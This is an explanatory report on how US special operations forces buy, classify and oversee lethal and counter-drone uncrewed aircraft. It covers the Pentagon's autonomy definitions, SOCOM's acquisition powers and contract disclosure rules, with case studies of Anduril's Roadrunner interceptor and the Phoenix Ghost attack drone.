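# Autonomous weapons in special operations: how lethal uncrewed aircraft are bought, kept secret and overseen

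## Autonomous weapons, special operations forces and how they buy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose its targets and attack them by itself after someone has activated it, with no further action by an operator. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sets American policy on such weapons. Many of the newest weapons that may fit the definition are small uncrewed aircraft. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it strikes its target. It is also called a loitering munition if it can circle while waiting for a target. An interceptor drone destroys other aircraft or drones.

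Special operations forces, the units that governments send on raids, hostage rescues and other small or sensitive missions, are often early buyers of lethal uncrewed aircraft, and they seldom publish much about what they buy. The United States has the fullest public record. Its special operations purchases run largely through US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which has buying powers that most military commands lack. SOCOM can use several kinds of agreement, including one that produces a public announcement and a database entry and another that leaves no public record.

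### The steps of a strike

A strike with a guided weapon has four steps. A person or machine finds an object, identifies it as, for example, a rocket launcher rather than a lorry, selects it for attack and engages it (uses force against it). Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by who or what selects the target.

A small team in a mountain valley might want to use a loitering munition to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. The aircraft carries a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises vehicles. A manufacturer could sell the same airframe in three versions.

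| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software scans the camera image and marks vehicles | Same | Same |
| Identify | Software labels one vehicle a launcher; the operator checks the picture | Software labels the vehicle; the operator can watch | Software labels the vehicle; nobody need be watching |
| Select | The operator picks that launcher | Software picks the launcher | Software picks the launcher |
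| Engage | The drone homes in on the operator's choice | The drone dives unless the operator calls it off | The drone dives, and the operator has no means of stopping it |

Under the Directive, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the final approach. The operator must still choose the individual target or "specific target group", which means a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of tanks, and not a model of tank. If the team tells its drone to attack the three launchers parked beside the bridge, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software determines which of the three it hits. If the team tells it to attack any launcher of that model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has named only a type and software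 selects the target.

Homing missiles complicate this distinction. Some switch on their seekers only after launch, out of the operator's sight, but the Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will encounter only the chosen targets. Relying on such tactics is reasonable for a missile that flies for a minute or two. It is less reasonable for a drone that circles over a road for an hour, because the drone passes many more vehicles. The Directive does not specify a flight time or search area beyond which a weapon stops counting as semi-autonomous.

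Officials and journalists often use different terms for these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons matches them to the Directive's terms, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the Directive's glossary treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under the Directive even if its supplier promises that a human can always intervene.

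Supervision also requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. For a drone, that takes a working radio link and enough time to use it. Yet the Congressional Research Service notes that one of the main attractions of autonomy is that it would let weapons operate where communications are poor or blocked. If an operator-supervised drone loses its link, its software settings determine whether it breaks off or continues unsupervised.

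A weapon's category therefore depends on its software and intended use as well as its hardware. Someone who inspects the wreck or watches a video of the strike often cannot tell which of the three versions flew. The Directive treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous, so it may need approval from senior officials. The policy does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. On a plain reading, this excludes a one-way drone that an operator flies by video all the way into its target.

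### Why special operations forces want small armed drones

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on special operations forces lists twelve core activities, including direct action (raids and other short strikes), special reconnaissance, counterterrorism, hostage rescue and unconventional warfare (broadly, working with resistance movements). The work often takes place in hostile or diplomatically sensitive areas and needs specialized equipment. About 70,000 people serve in the headquarters of U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) and its Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine components.

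One can readily infer that small armed drones suit these missions. A team of a dozen cannot bring artillery, and a jet may be an hour away when a target appears for five minutes. A drone that fits in a backpack or on a light vehicle lets the team strike on its own. It also suits deniable missions, in which a government wants to be able to refuse to confirm its part. There is no pilot to capture, and a cheap aircraft built from commercial parts is harder to connect to its owner than a fighter is. Autonomy also helps the team stay hidden, because a drone that needs no constant radio link gives an enemy fewer signals to trace.

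Special operations forces also have a reason to avoid autonomy and keep an operator watching the video feed. A drone that strikes the wrong vehicle in a country where the team is not supposed to be can do more political harm than a missed target. Small armed drones can be useful on such missions without being autonomous, so a purchase by special operations forces is little evidence of whether a drone is an autonomous weapon.

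### SOCOM's buying powers

A combatant command directs forces in operations, either in a region such as the Pacific or for a particular function. Most have no general power to buy equipment, so the Army, Navy and Air Force buy it, each under a civilian secretary. SOCOM, which Congress created in 1986 legislation, was the first combatant command to receive acquisition authority and its own budget line for training and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018). Only Cyber Command has since received anything similar, on a smaller scale. Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the SOCOM commander responsible for developing and acquiring "special operations-peculiar equipment" and provides for an acquisition executive on the commander's staff. SOCOM's web page *Acquisition Authority* identifies the command's budget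 line as Major Force Program-11.

The word "peculiar" limits SOCOM to buying what only special operations forces need, while the services supply whatever everyone uses. For example, the Air Force provides a C-130 transport aircraft, and SOCOM pays for the weapons and navigation systems that turn it into an AC-130J gunship.

SOCOM has a reputation for buying quickly, which it owes to the small size of its programmes rather than to exemptions from the rules. The Congressional Research Service found in 2018 that the command followed the same procurement regulations as the services and in some respects had less authority than they did. Pentagon programmes get more scrutiny as they cross set cost thresholds, and in January 2018 SOCOM had no programme in the highest cost category, against 150 in the military departments. One of its largest, a terrain-following radar with an estimated procurement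 cost of about $391 million, could have doubled in price without triggering the report to Congress that the law requires when a major programme overruns. A first batch of small drones costing a few tens of millions of dollars is far below that threshold. Lower-level officials can also make decisions without sending them up the hierarchy. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts lists speed and flexible buying authority among the reasons the Pentagon placed DAWG, its mass drone-buying group, under SOCOM.

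### The civilian supervisor

At SOCOM, acquisition authority belongs to a four-star officer, whereas in the services it belongs to the civilian secretary. The officer's civilian counterpart is the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict. Congress created the post along with the command and strengthened it in 2016 to make it more like that of a service secretary. The assistant secretary supervises the command's budget and is supposed to check that its programmes fit within it, but has no power to buy or to direct the official who does.

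*Special Operations Forces* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines the executive branch for Congress, looks at how this works in practice. The auditors found two positions in the assistant secretary's office dedicated to monitoring SOCOM acquisitions. Those two officials concentrated on six "special interest" programmes and followed five more through monthly slides. SOCOM had over 80 active programmes, not counting classified ones, so the office was actively monitoring less than 15 per cent of them. Five of the six special interest programmes were undersea programmes and the sixth was Armed Overwatch, a light aircraft with a crew, so none was an armed drone.

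Even those six had trouble getting access. In February 2025 SOCOM's acquisition executive refused a request from the assistant secretary's staff to attend a briefing on a special interest programme. That November the staff learned of a two-day meeting about trouble with Armed Overwatch only after it had ended. SOCOM officials told the auditors that the staff still got the same information as before in the open part of the monthly reviews, and that the November talks with contractors were too sensitive for a wider audience. Both explanations may be true, but the office still depends on the command to learn what to ask about, and GAO concluded that it could not do its oversight work effectively. Thirteen people had held the assistant secretary's post since 2017, and that turnover probably made oversight harder.

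Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began to change this arrangement in a memo dated 2 November 2026, which gave the office a second title, the Office of Strategic Services, after the American intelligence and commando service of the Second World War. According to Roza (2026), in *The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions*, Hegseth can on his own authority move 100 staff and $45 million to the office and treat its head as the equal of the service secretaries. Raising the post to under secretary requires Congress. The Pentagon's announcement also promised the office direct acquisition authority, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy cannot take full effect without changes to existing law. Until Congress makes them, the SOCOM commander still holds the statutory power to buy. The extra staff could help sooner, because two people were doing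 the monitoring in March.

### Four ways to buy, and what each leaves on the record

**Ordinary contracts** follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchases, and a Pentagon supplement to it. Under *205.303 Announcement of contract awards*, a clause of the supplement, the Pentagon publicly announces contract actions with a face value above $9 million. It counts an umbrella contract once, at its estimated total, so later orders within that total need no separate announcement. Contracting officers also file reports in the Federal Procurement Data System, a public database with fields for the supplier, the dates and the value. *PGI 204.6*, the Pentagon's guidance on these reports, delays their public release until 90 days after signature to reduce the risk to military operations. In rare circumstances, it also lets officers enter a generic code instead of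 the supplier's own, so the entry has no usable supplier name.

Both rules are being revised, so the $9 million and 90-day figures may change. In June 2026 the council that maintains the federal rulebook proposed making announcements of large awards optional, though agencies would still have to post awards on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon has been replacing its supplement through temporary deviations effective 1 February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*.

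**Other transaction agreements** are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the Pentagon and the company negotiate the terms from scratch. This appeals to young technology companies that have no accounting system for government work. The Pentagon uses these agreements mostly for prototypes. If a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to production with the same company without another competition. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that their use grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

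The database also covers these agreements, but its entries can be misleading. About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies and universities with a management organisation that handles the paperwork. The database often lists that organisation as the vendor. One such firm, Advanced Technology International, is listed with $15.5 billion over four years, most of which it passed on to consortium members. An outsider who searches for a drone maker by name can therefore miss an award the company received. GAO found that the Pentagon itself could not systematically track which prototypes had led to production under standard contracts.

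Sometimes the company itself makes a deal public. In October 2026 the start-up Smack Technologies announced an agreement with SOCOM worth up to $7.5 million for military planning software, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning*. The sum is below the level at which even an ordinary contract would have to be announced. Young companies want to impress investors, and their publicity may be the first public sign of a small deal.

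Under a **cooperative research and development agreement**, a government laboratory or command shares staff, facilities, equipment or know-how with a company. The company may contribute money, but the law does not let the government pay the company, so the agreement is not a purchase and there is no award to announce. The law also shields commercially sensitive results from disclosure for up to five years. SOCOM signed one of these agreements with the defence company Leidos in 2022 for the Havoc Spear, a small cruise missile. *AFSOC gunship launches new Havoc Spear cruise missiles at targets in Africa* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that an AC-130 gunship had fired two of the missiles in combat in spring 2026, and that officials declined to identify the adversary or the types of target. In July, after the missile's first use in combat, the Pentagon announced a $27.2 million contract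 modification to buy it.

**Classified contracts** leave no entry, because the Pentagon's guidance tells contracting officers not to report contracts, agreements or orders that are themselves classified. The federal rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, also exempts actions whose reporting would compromise national security. A missing entry could therefore mean that the purchase never happened, is classified, is less than 90 days old, or is listed under the name of a consortium manager.

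### Levels of secrecy

The United States classifies information by how much its release could harm national security. The release of Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who wants access needs a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason, known as a need to know. Classification applies to individual pieces of information about a weapon, so a drone's existence can be public while its range is Secret and the weaknesses of its recognition software are Top Secret.

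A special access program puts tighter limits on who may know than ordinary classification does at the same level. Officials keep a list of the people admitted, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not get anyone onto it. There are three degrees:

- In an **acknowledged** program the government admits that the program exists, and usually what it is broadly for, while the details stay classified. Its funding generally appears in the open budget.
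- In an **unacknowledged** program the existence is itself a secret. People who work on it may not confirm it to outsiders, and the budget hides the money or carries it under a heading that does not reveal the program.
- A **waived** program is an unacknowledged one for which the Secretary of Defense has also set aside the normal reports to Congress, so that only a few committee leaders hear of it.

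If the loitering munition in the valley belonged to an acknowledged program, budget documents might give its name and yearly funding, but they would give neither if the program were unacknowledged. Even for an acknowledged program, the documents probably wouldn't explain how the munition selects targets.

A company may also announce an order, perhaps with a price and a quantity, without naming the buyer, whom the trade calls an undisclosed customer. The buyer's name may be withheld because it is classified, because the contract has a confidentiality clause or because the customer asked, and the company rarely says which.

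## The Roadrunner interceptor: an unnamed customer found in public records

On 1 December 2023 the California company Anduril Industries unveiled Roadrunner, a small jet-powered drone that takes off and lands vertically, and Roadrunner-M, an explosive version that destroys other aircraft. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, and its chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, told reporters that a US government customer had already bought the weapon and assessed it in operational conditions. They declined to name the customer. According to Defense One's *Anduril unveils jet-powered interceptor designed to down enemy drones, missiles* (2023), they also could not say whether or where the customer had deployed it.

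Reporters soon identified SOCOM as the likely customer. 404 Media, a technology news site, took about 25 seconds to find a procurement record in which SOCOM had signed for a "Roadrunner". The name also appeared in a Pentagon budget document for fiscal year 2024. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that budget request too, and Inside Defense credited it with doing so first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This new AI-powered drone is both a bomb and a boomerang* (2023), SOCOM paid Anduril $12.5 million in December 2022 for "Roadrunner CUxS Hardware". In March 2023 it requested $19.15 million to speed up development, testing and operational assessment of a "Roadrunner Group3 interceptor". CUxS is SOCOM's abbreviation for counter-drone equipment, and Group 3 is the Pentagon's class for mid-sized drones weighing less than 1,320 pounds.

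On the day of the unveiling, a social media user noticed that military briefing slides from earlier in 2023 listed "Road Runner" as a SOCOM counter-drone programme, as The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover* reported.

404 Media wrote that the customer was "likely" SOCOM, and it was right to be cautious. A procurement record shows which office signed and paid. SOCOM buys for many units, and its main contract with Anduril also covers work for the Army and Navy, so the unit that tested Roadrunner may not appear in the record.

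### From launch to strike or return

Roadrunner is about five feet tall and flies on two small turbojets that Anduril builds itself. Between missions it sits in a climate-controlled box, which the company calls a nest. The box automatically checks the aircraft for months at a time, and an operator can launch Roadrunner remotely. Roadrunner-M carries a high-explosive warhead with a proximity fuse, according to FlightGlobal, so it can destroy a target by exploding close to it. If the operator decides against a strike, the aircraft flies back and lands upright on fold-out legs. It can take off again after refuelling, which Luckey said takes a couple of minutes.

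In 2023 Anduril put the Roadrunner's price in the "low six figures". The newest Patriot interceptor cost about $5.2 million, according to The War Zone's reading of the Army's budget request, and Brose argued that nobody wants to fire such missiles at drones that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Firing an ordinary anti-aircraft missile means deciding to destroy the target, but the Roadrunner is reusable, so an operator can launch one at the first sign of something on the radar, look at the object through the drone's sensors and call the drone back if the object is harmless.

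Bloomberg watched Anduril demonstrate an interception in Nevada in November 2023, and The War Zone summarised Bloomberg's account. A sensor tower detected and tracked a target drone. Anduril's command software, Lattice, received the drone's speed and trajectory, and the test pilot received a picture of it. The pilot marked the drone as hostile and launched a Roadrunner-M, which flew towards the target and sent back its own images. The pilot then ordered the interceptor to engage. Anduril also wanted to show the landing, so the interceptor did not explode. It returned to base after a proximity sensor registered that it had come close enough to the target.

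In that demonstration, a person judged the target hostile and decided when to launch and whether to strike, while software tracked the target and steered the interceptor. Because the pilot had selected a specific aircraft, the engagement was semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Parsch (2025), in *Anduril Roadrunner*, describes a similar division of work, in which the drone can circle over an area and attacks an identified target by itself once an operator gives the command. Anduril's smaller interceptor, the quadcopter Anvil, also tracks targets autonomously and intercepts them on an operator's command, according to the U.S. Marine Corps (2026).

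It is less clear whether Roadrunner-M has another mode in which software selects the target. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril develops new Roadrunner drones that it says can perform air defense* (2023), Luckey said that its onboard sensors and processor let it find a target, calculate a path and engage, although outside radars can also direct it. Brose said the company had only begun adding autonomy and wanted groups of the aircraft to work together. Anduril intends one person to manage several Roadrunners at once. During a mass attack, that person would have little time to study each picture, and the temptation to let software choose targets would grow. Directive 3000.09 determines whether an interceptor with such a mode needs senior review.

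Anduril also claims a wider range of targets for Roadrunner than SOCOM does. Luckey said it could take on anything from the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, at the low end, to full-size aircraft. SOCOM's budget request mentioned only Group 3 drones.

### From one buyer to several

In October 2024 Anduril announced a $250 million Pentagon order for 500 Roadrunner-Ms and a number of Pulsar portable jammers. C4ISRNET's *Anduril lands $250 million Pentagon contract for drone defense system* (2024) reported that a spokesperson again declined to name the customer, this time citing "security concerns", and would not confirm whether the order was part of the company's existing SOCOM contract. The company said the weapons would go to several military services in regions where drones threatened US forces.

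Four weeks later, SOCOM posted a notice that makes a connection to the October order plausible. According to HigherGov's *USSOCOM Counter Unmanned Systems (C-UxS) Systems Integration Partner (SIP) J&A Ceiling Increase* (2024), the command wanted to raise the limit on its Anduril contract from $968 million to $1.92 billion. It cited urgent counter-drone needs of its own, the Army, the Marine Corps and other agencies, and expected Congress's supplementary funds for Ukraine and Israel to cover them. The timing and the involvement of several services fit the October order. But the notice lists types of work, such as integration and training, and names no weapons, so the connection remains an inference.

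Other buyers have been easier to identify. In March 2025 the Navy said it intended to put Roadrunner-M on some of its Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, Parsch notes. On 5 June 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale to Kuwait worth an estimated $1.98 billion. The package includes Roadrunner-M and Anvil interceptors with their launch boxes, Pulsar jammers, several kinds of sensor tower, and Lattice, according to Binnie's *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (2026). Breaking Defense's *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait* (2026) reported that the announcement came days after Iranian missiles and drones hit Kuwait's airport and killed one person. In a public statement quoted in AFP's *US authorizes sale of $2 bn in anti-drone weapons to Kuwait* (2026), the department explained its approval by describing Kuwait as a major ally and a force for stability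 in the region. US law requires the government to notify Congress of arms sales this large, and the notice normally names the country, so more detail was made public about Kuwait's planned purchase than about the Pentagon's own 2024 order.

The evidence that Roadrunner has been used in combat is thin. C-UAS Hub's *Anduril Secures $250 Million U.S. DoD Contract* reported that it had been on operational deployment for "combat evaluation" since January 2024, and Parsch attributes the same claim to Anduril, the seller. Such an evaluation puts a weapon where it might have to fight, but does not establish that a Roadrunner has ever destroyed an enemy drone.

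### Rules that can silence a supplier

Anduril did not identify a rule that prevented it from naming the customer. Its executives said in 2023 that they were not allowed to give the name, and Luckey told DefenseScoop that it was "sensitive information". In 2024 the company cited security concerns but was no more specific. Several kinds of restriction could explain these answers.

The most ordinary restriction that may have kept Anduril from naming its customer is a standard Pentagon contract clause called Disclosure of Information. In 2023, the clause barred a company from releasing unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, without the contracting officer's written approval. The company had to apply at least ten business days ahead and specify what it wanted to release, in what form and why. Information already in the public domain was exempt. If this clause was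 the only restriction on Anduril, the company could arguably have named SOCOM without asking, because SOCOM had put Roadrunner in a published budget request. But a company that hopes for more orders from the same office has little reason to risk a dispute over the exemption.

A classification guide is stricter. Officials write one for a classified programme to set out which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. A guide could leave Roadrunner's existence unclassified but classify the fact that a particular unit has it. Under the executive order that governs classification, a leak does not by itself declassify anything, so people with clearances may have to refuse to confirm information that newspapers have already published. SOCOM's budget request, however, was an official publication, not a leak. If a guide classified the command's purchase, officials violated it when they printed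 the name. It seems more likely that any such guide protected something narrower, such as the unit or the place where it tested the weapon.

Under the practice of operational security, military staffs identify details that would help an enemy, such as delivery dates or the names of bases, and try to keep them out of public view even if they are unclassified. They may ask a supplier to do the same. Such a request would explain Anduril's vague wording just as well as a classification rule would.

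Foreign suppliers also announce sales to unnamed buyers, sometimes under quite different laws, such as Israel's military censorship.

### What the government publishes about a purchase

Contracting officers and budget staff follow their own publication rules, regardless of what a supplier has agreed to keep secret. Under those rules, they had published the buyer's name in several places before Roadrunner was unveiled.

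The Pentagon's **daily contract announcements** had linked SOCOM to Anduril almost two years earlier. HigherGov's *H9240222D0001*, an entry on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, reproduces the announcement from January 2022. It describes a ten-year umbrella contract, worth up to $968 million, for counter-drone systems. Twelve companies or teams had submitted proposals for the prototype stage, and Anduril received the production contract as a follow-on. The announcement does not mention Roadrunner. SOCOM probably bought its first Roadrunners through an order under this contract, in which case the $12.5 million purchase would not have needed a separate announcement.

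The order still needed an entry in the procurement database. With the usual 90-day delay, a purchase made in December 2022 would have become visible in March 2023, more than eight months before Anduril unveiled the aircraft. Each entry includes a short description of what the government bought, and this one included the product's name. SOCOM evidently did not treat the purchase itself as classified, or there would have been no entry.

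Entries can also be wrong or out of date. HigherGov lists the money committed under Anduril's contract as $985 million in one place and $1.01 billion in another, and compares both with the old $968 million limit. It also attributes SOCOM's notice about raising that limit to the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, so anyone who relies on a single entry may get the buyer wrong.

**Budget books** are the volumes in which each part of the Pentagon explains its annual request to Congress. The $19.15 million request appeared there in March 2023, with a few words on its purpose. That month SOCOM also published a wish list of items it would buy if Congress gave it more money. A $92.19 million item to speed up the defeat of Group 3 drones ranked sixth on the list (USSOCOM, 2023). The entry reads "Description is classified", but it divides the sum into $11.3 million for research, $49.9 million for procurement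 and $31.1 million for operations and maintenance. Some of the money may have been for Roadrunner, a Group 3 interceptor that SOCOM wanted to accelerate, but the list does not name the weapon and SOCOM may have had others in mind.

**Freedom of information requests** can produce the contract itself. Anyone may ask an agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as those for classified information, confidential business information and personal privacy. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. A successful request can yield a document like the 24-page contract that Washington Headquarters Services (2023), a Pentagon support agency, signed with Anduril in June of that year and has since released, with redactions, in an online reading room. It helps to know the buyer's name, because each part of the Pentagon handles requests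 for its own records. Someone who does not know that SOCOM bought a weapon may write to the wrong office and be told, truthfully, that it has no records.

Together, these sources still left much of the Roadrunner purchase unexplained. Luckey said the aircraft was going into an initial production run of hundreds. At $200,000 each, $12.5 million would buy about 60, assuming none of it went on nests, testing or support. Either the customer planned to spend much more than the Roadrunner record showed, or other money came from a source not labelled "Roadrunner". By October 2024, Anduril had secured nearly $350 million in contracts for Roadrunner and Pulsar, according to C-UAS Hub, far more than the named purchases found in 2023.

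### Testing the reasons for silence

The usual justification for withholding a customer's name is that it could help enemies, since a buyer's identity can reveal who will have a weapon and roughly where it might appear. But an enemy could already find SOCOM's name, the class of drone it wanted Roadrunner to shoot down and the stage that development had reached. Anduril also volunteered the approximate price, the size of the first production run and the fact that the weapon had undergone an operational assessment. It withheld the range, top speed and warhead size, which would tell an enemy planning a drone attack much more than SOCOM's name would.

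If Anduril had confirmed the buyer, it would still have removed some doubt for foreign intelligence analysts, who have to consider that a single database entry may be a mistake, a cancelled order or a different product with the same name. The benefit of silence was real but small here, because the database entry, the budget request and the briefing slides all agreed.

The Pentagon has not applied the argument consistently either. Eight days after Anduril announced its 2024 order for an unnamed customer, the government published an award notice for another Anduril counter-drone contract. The notice, *PM GBAD MADIS Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Engagement System (CES)* (2024), gives the supplier, the contract number and a value of $200 million, and its title identifies the Marine Corps air defence programme that was buying. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Army Secretary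 Dan Driscoll told lawmakers that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones within about eight days of the war starting, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones* (2026). Driscoll evidently saw more advantage in publicity than in silence, perhaps because a large stock of cheap interceptors may discourage attacks. Special operations forces can argue that their case is different because they deploy in small numbers to places where the United States does not advertise its presence, but that is a stronger reason to keep the locations secret than to withhold the buyer's name.

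Protecting host countries is a stronger reason. A government may let American special operations forces use a base on condition that nobody talks about it, and news of a new weapon there could cause it trouble at home or make the base a target. This would explain why Anduril's executives could not discuss deployment, but not why they could not name SOCOM, which operates in many countries. Officials also withhold locations inside the United States. When US forces countered a drone over a "strategic" installation in early 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave no details of the location, according to Army Times' *US countered drone threat over 'strategic' installation in early hours*.

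Anduril's commercial interests mostly favoured naming the buyer. The company was trying to win large contracts from older rivals, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. A named military buyer would have helped with both. An unnamed one was still useful, since Luckey could tell investors and other customers that the US government had bought and assessed the weapon, and they had no easy way to ask the buyer what it thought. A company may also want to keep competitors from learning whom to approach and what price to undercut, but Anduril's competitors already knew. SOCOM had announced the umbrella contract publicly, and its slides for industry, such as USSOCOM's *PEO SOF Warrior Overview* from 2026, name Anduril as the company that integrates its counter-drone systems.

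There is no direct evidence that anyone withheld the customer's name to avoid controversy. Anduril did consider how the weapon would sound to the public. Luckey said that its developers first called it Rogue, then decided "you shouldn't call AI-powered weapons 'Rogue.'" But the company also invited reporters to its headquarters and showed them a video of Roadrunner-M destroying a drone, which suggests it was not trying to avoid attention. A weapon built to shoot down drones and missiles is also easier to defend in public than one built to kill people. Keeping the buyer secret can still prevent awkward questions, such as whether an official has reviewed the weapon's autonomy, even if nobody intended that.

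The simplest explanation may be that silence was the default. Under the standard clause, a company needs permission to speak. An official who approves a disclosure takes the blame if it does harm, while one who refuses permission, or never gets round to giving it, takes no risk. Meanwhile, the people who fill in database entries and write budget books are instructed to publish. Together, these rules can easily leave a supplier unable to name a customer whose name anyone can look up in public records. This is an inference from the rules and the sequence of events, since neither Anduril's answers nor SOCOM's records contain a motive.

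Critics of government secrecy object to such cases even when the secret itself is trivial. In 1997 a commission created by Congress and led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that officials would protect important secrets better if they kept fewer of them. When a company refuses to reveal a name that a reporter can find in 25 seconds, people have less reason to think the next refusal is justified, though it may protect something important.

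### When scattered facts add up

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that facts harmless on their own can be revealing when combined. In December 2022 an outsider could learn very little from the words "Roadrunner CUxS Hardware", because nobody outside the programme knew what a Roadrunner was. The budget request of March 2023 added the class of target. Anduril's unveiling then supplied pictures, an approximate price and a description of how the weapon worked, which allowed outsiders to understand the old database entry. On this view the company was right not to confirm the connection, since its own announcement had made the connection possible.

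Later orders under SOCOM's contract with Anduril show how much a reader can infer from public records. HigherGov's *H9240222D0001-H9240226FE024* (2026) lists an $8.2 million order from April 2026 labelled "NORTHCOM Kit#3". NORTHCOM is US Northern Command, which defends North America, so the label identifies the recipient and suggests that there are at least two other kits. The drone incident that officials would not locate involved Northern Command and a portable kit with an Anduril sensor. If the order is for the same sort of kit, a reader can begin to estimate how many sites the command can protect at once. HigherGov's *H9240222D0001-H9240226FE013* (2026) lists a $3.1 million order from January for an "AFSOC Passive Kit". This label identifies the Air Force's special operations command as the recipient and suggests that the kit may use sensors that detect drones without sending out signals.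 The entries also give start and end dates, which someone could use to guess when equipment will arrive.

The executive order on classification accepts this reasoning. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that needs protection and that the separate facts do not show. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 that the theory was essentially valid, but that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. He urged courts to be more sceptical of such claims. Almost any fact might reveal something when combined with others, so the theory gives officials no obvious point at which to stop withholding.

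In Roadrunner's case, the theory supports more careful labelling in 2022 better than it supports withholding the customer's name in 2023. By the time Anduril declined to name its customer, SOCOM had already published the pieces of information and could not take them back. The command can write entries that reveal much less. HigherGov's *H9240222D0001-H9240226FE027* (2026) lists an $85.8 million order to Anduril from April 2026 with no description beyond an order number and the words "Ghost Shield". The entry shows who is paying and that the work runs until late November, but not whether the money buys interceptors, jammers or sensor towers.

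## Phoenix Ghost and LUCAS: an attack drone revealed late and one announced early

Roadrunner's supplier publicized the weapon without naming the buyer. The Pentagon had done the reverse in April 2022, when it listed 121 drones called Phoenix Ghost in a package of military aid to Ukraine. The public had never heard of the drone, and more than two years passed before anyone could reliably match the name to a picture. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, was more open about another one-way attack drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). In December 2025 it announced that a new squadron had received the drones, and it released photographs of them lined up at a base.

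### The origins of Phoenix Ghost

AEVEX Aerospace, the Californian company that makes Phoenix Ghost, had never built a drone before the war in Ukraine. It supplied pilots for surveillance aircraft, analysed the data those aircraft collected and modified aircraft for government customers. Its co-founder, Brian Raduenz, had served in Big Safari, an Air Force office that gets weapons into use quickly by skipping much of the usual procedure. He then went into business to support that office.

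According to Bogaisky (2024), in *The Mysterious Phoenix Ghost Drones Of The Ukraine War*, the Pentagon asked in early 2022 for a system that would "reduce the movement of a large armed organization", meaning the Russian columns heading for Kyiv. AEVEX partnered with Tribe Aerospace, a Florida firm of about 20 people that built replicas of enemy drones for American forces to evaluate. On 17 April, the two companies won a contract to deliver 121 armed drones within three months, under a programme run by Big Safari.

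The partners chose a Tribe model called Dagger, a copy of an enemy drone that had crashed at an American base. Dagger's body was a cardboard mailing tube wrapped in carbon fibre. Tribe had some in stock and could make 20 a month, but the team still had to build a warhead to fit inside the six-foot body and an arming system to keep it from exploding early. For later orders, AEVEX also armed hundreds of drones that another manufacturer had designed as targets for air defence crews. AEVEX bought Tribe that October.

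Fortune (2022) reported a slightly different account from the Pentagon five days after the contract. The Pentagon spokesman John Kirby had said that development began long before the invasion, reasoning that nobody could have 120 drones on the shelf if they had only started building in late February. *Secretive Phoenix Ghost Kamikaze Drones Rushed To Ukraine* (Newdick, Cohen and Trevithick, 2024) also dates the project to before the invasion. These accounts are compatible if the companies were adding a new weapon to an old airframe. But Kirby's answer suggested a finished stockpile, when the companies had just begun a three-month rush to arm the drones.

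### How many drones went to Ukraine

The United States promised 121 Phoenix Ghosts in April 2022, 580 in July and 1,100 in November, about 1,800 in all. The real number is probably much higher. Newdick and colleagues cite a report that AEVEX had delivered 4,000 drones under US military contracts by June 2024. By December 2024, the company had told Bogaisky that it had sent more than 5,000 to Ukraine alone.

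Spending figures support the larger numbers. By August 2024 the Pentagon had committed about $576 million to buying these drones for Ukraine. That would be $320,000 each for 1,800 drones, but a Dagger cost $49,000 and the basic version of its larger successor, Disruptor, costs $69,000. For 5,000 drones, it would be about $115,000 each, which leaves a plausible amount for launchers, control equipment, development and more expensive models. If the company's figure is right, the 1,800 publicly pledged were little more than a third of the drones delivered.

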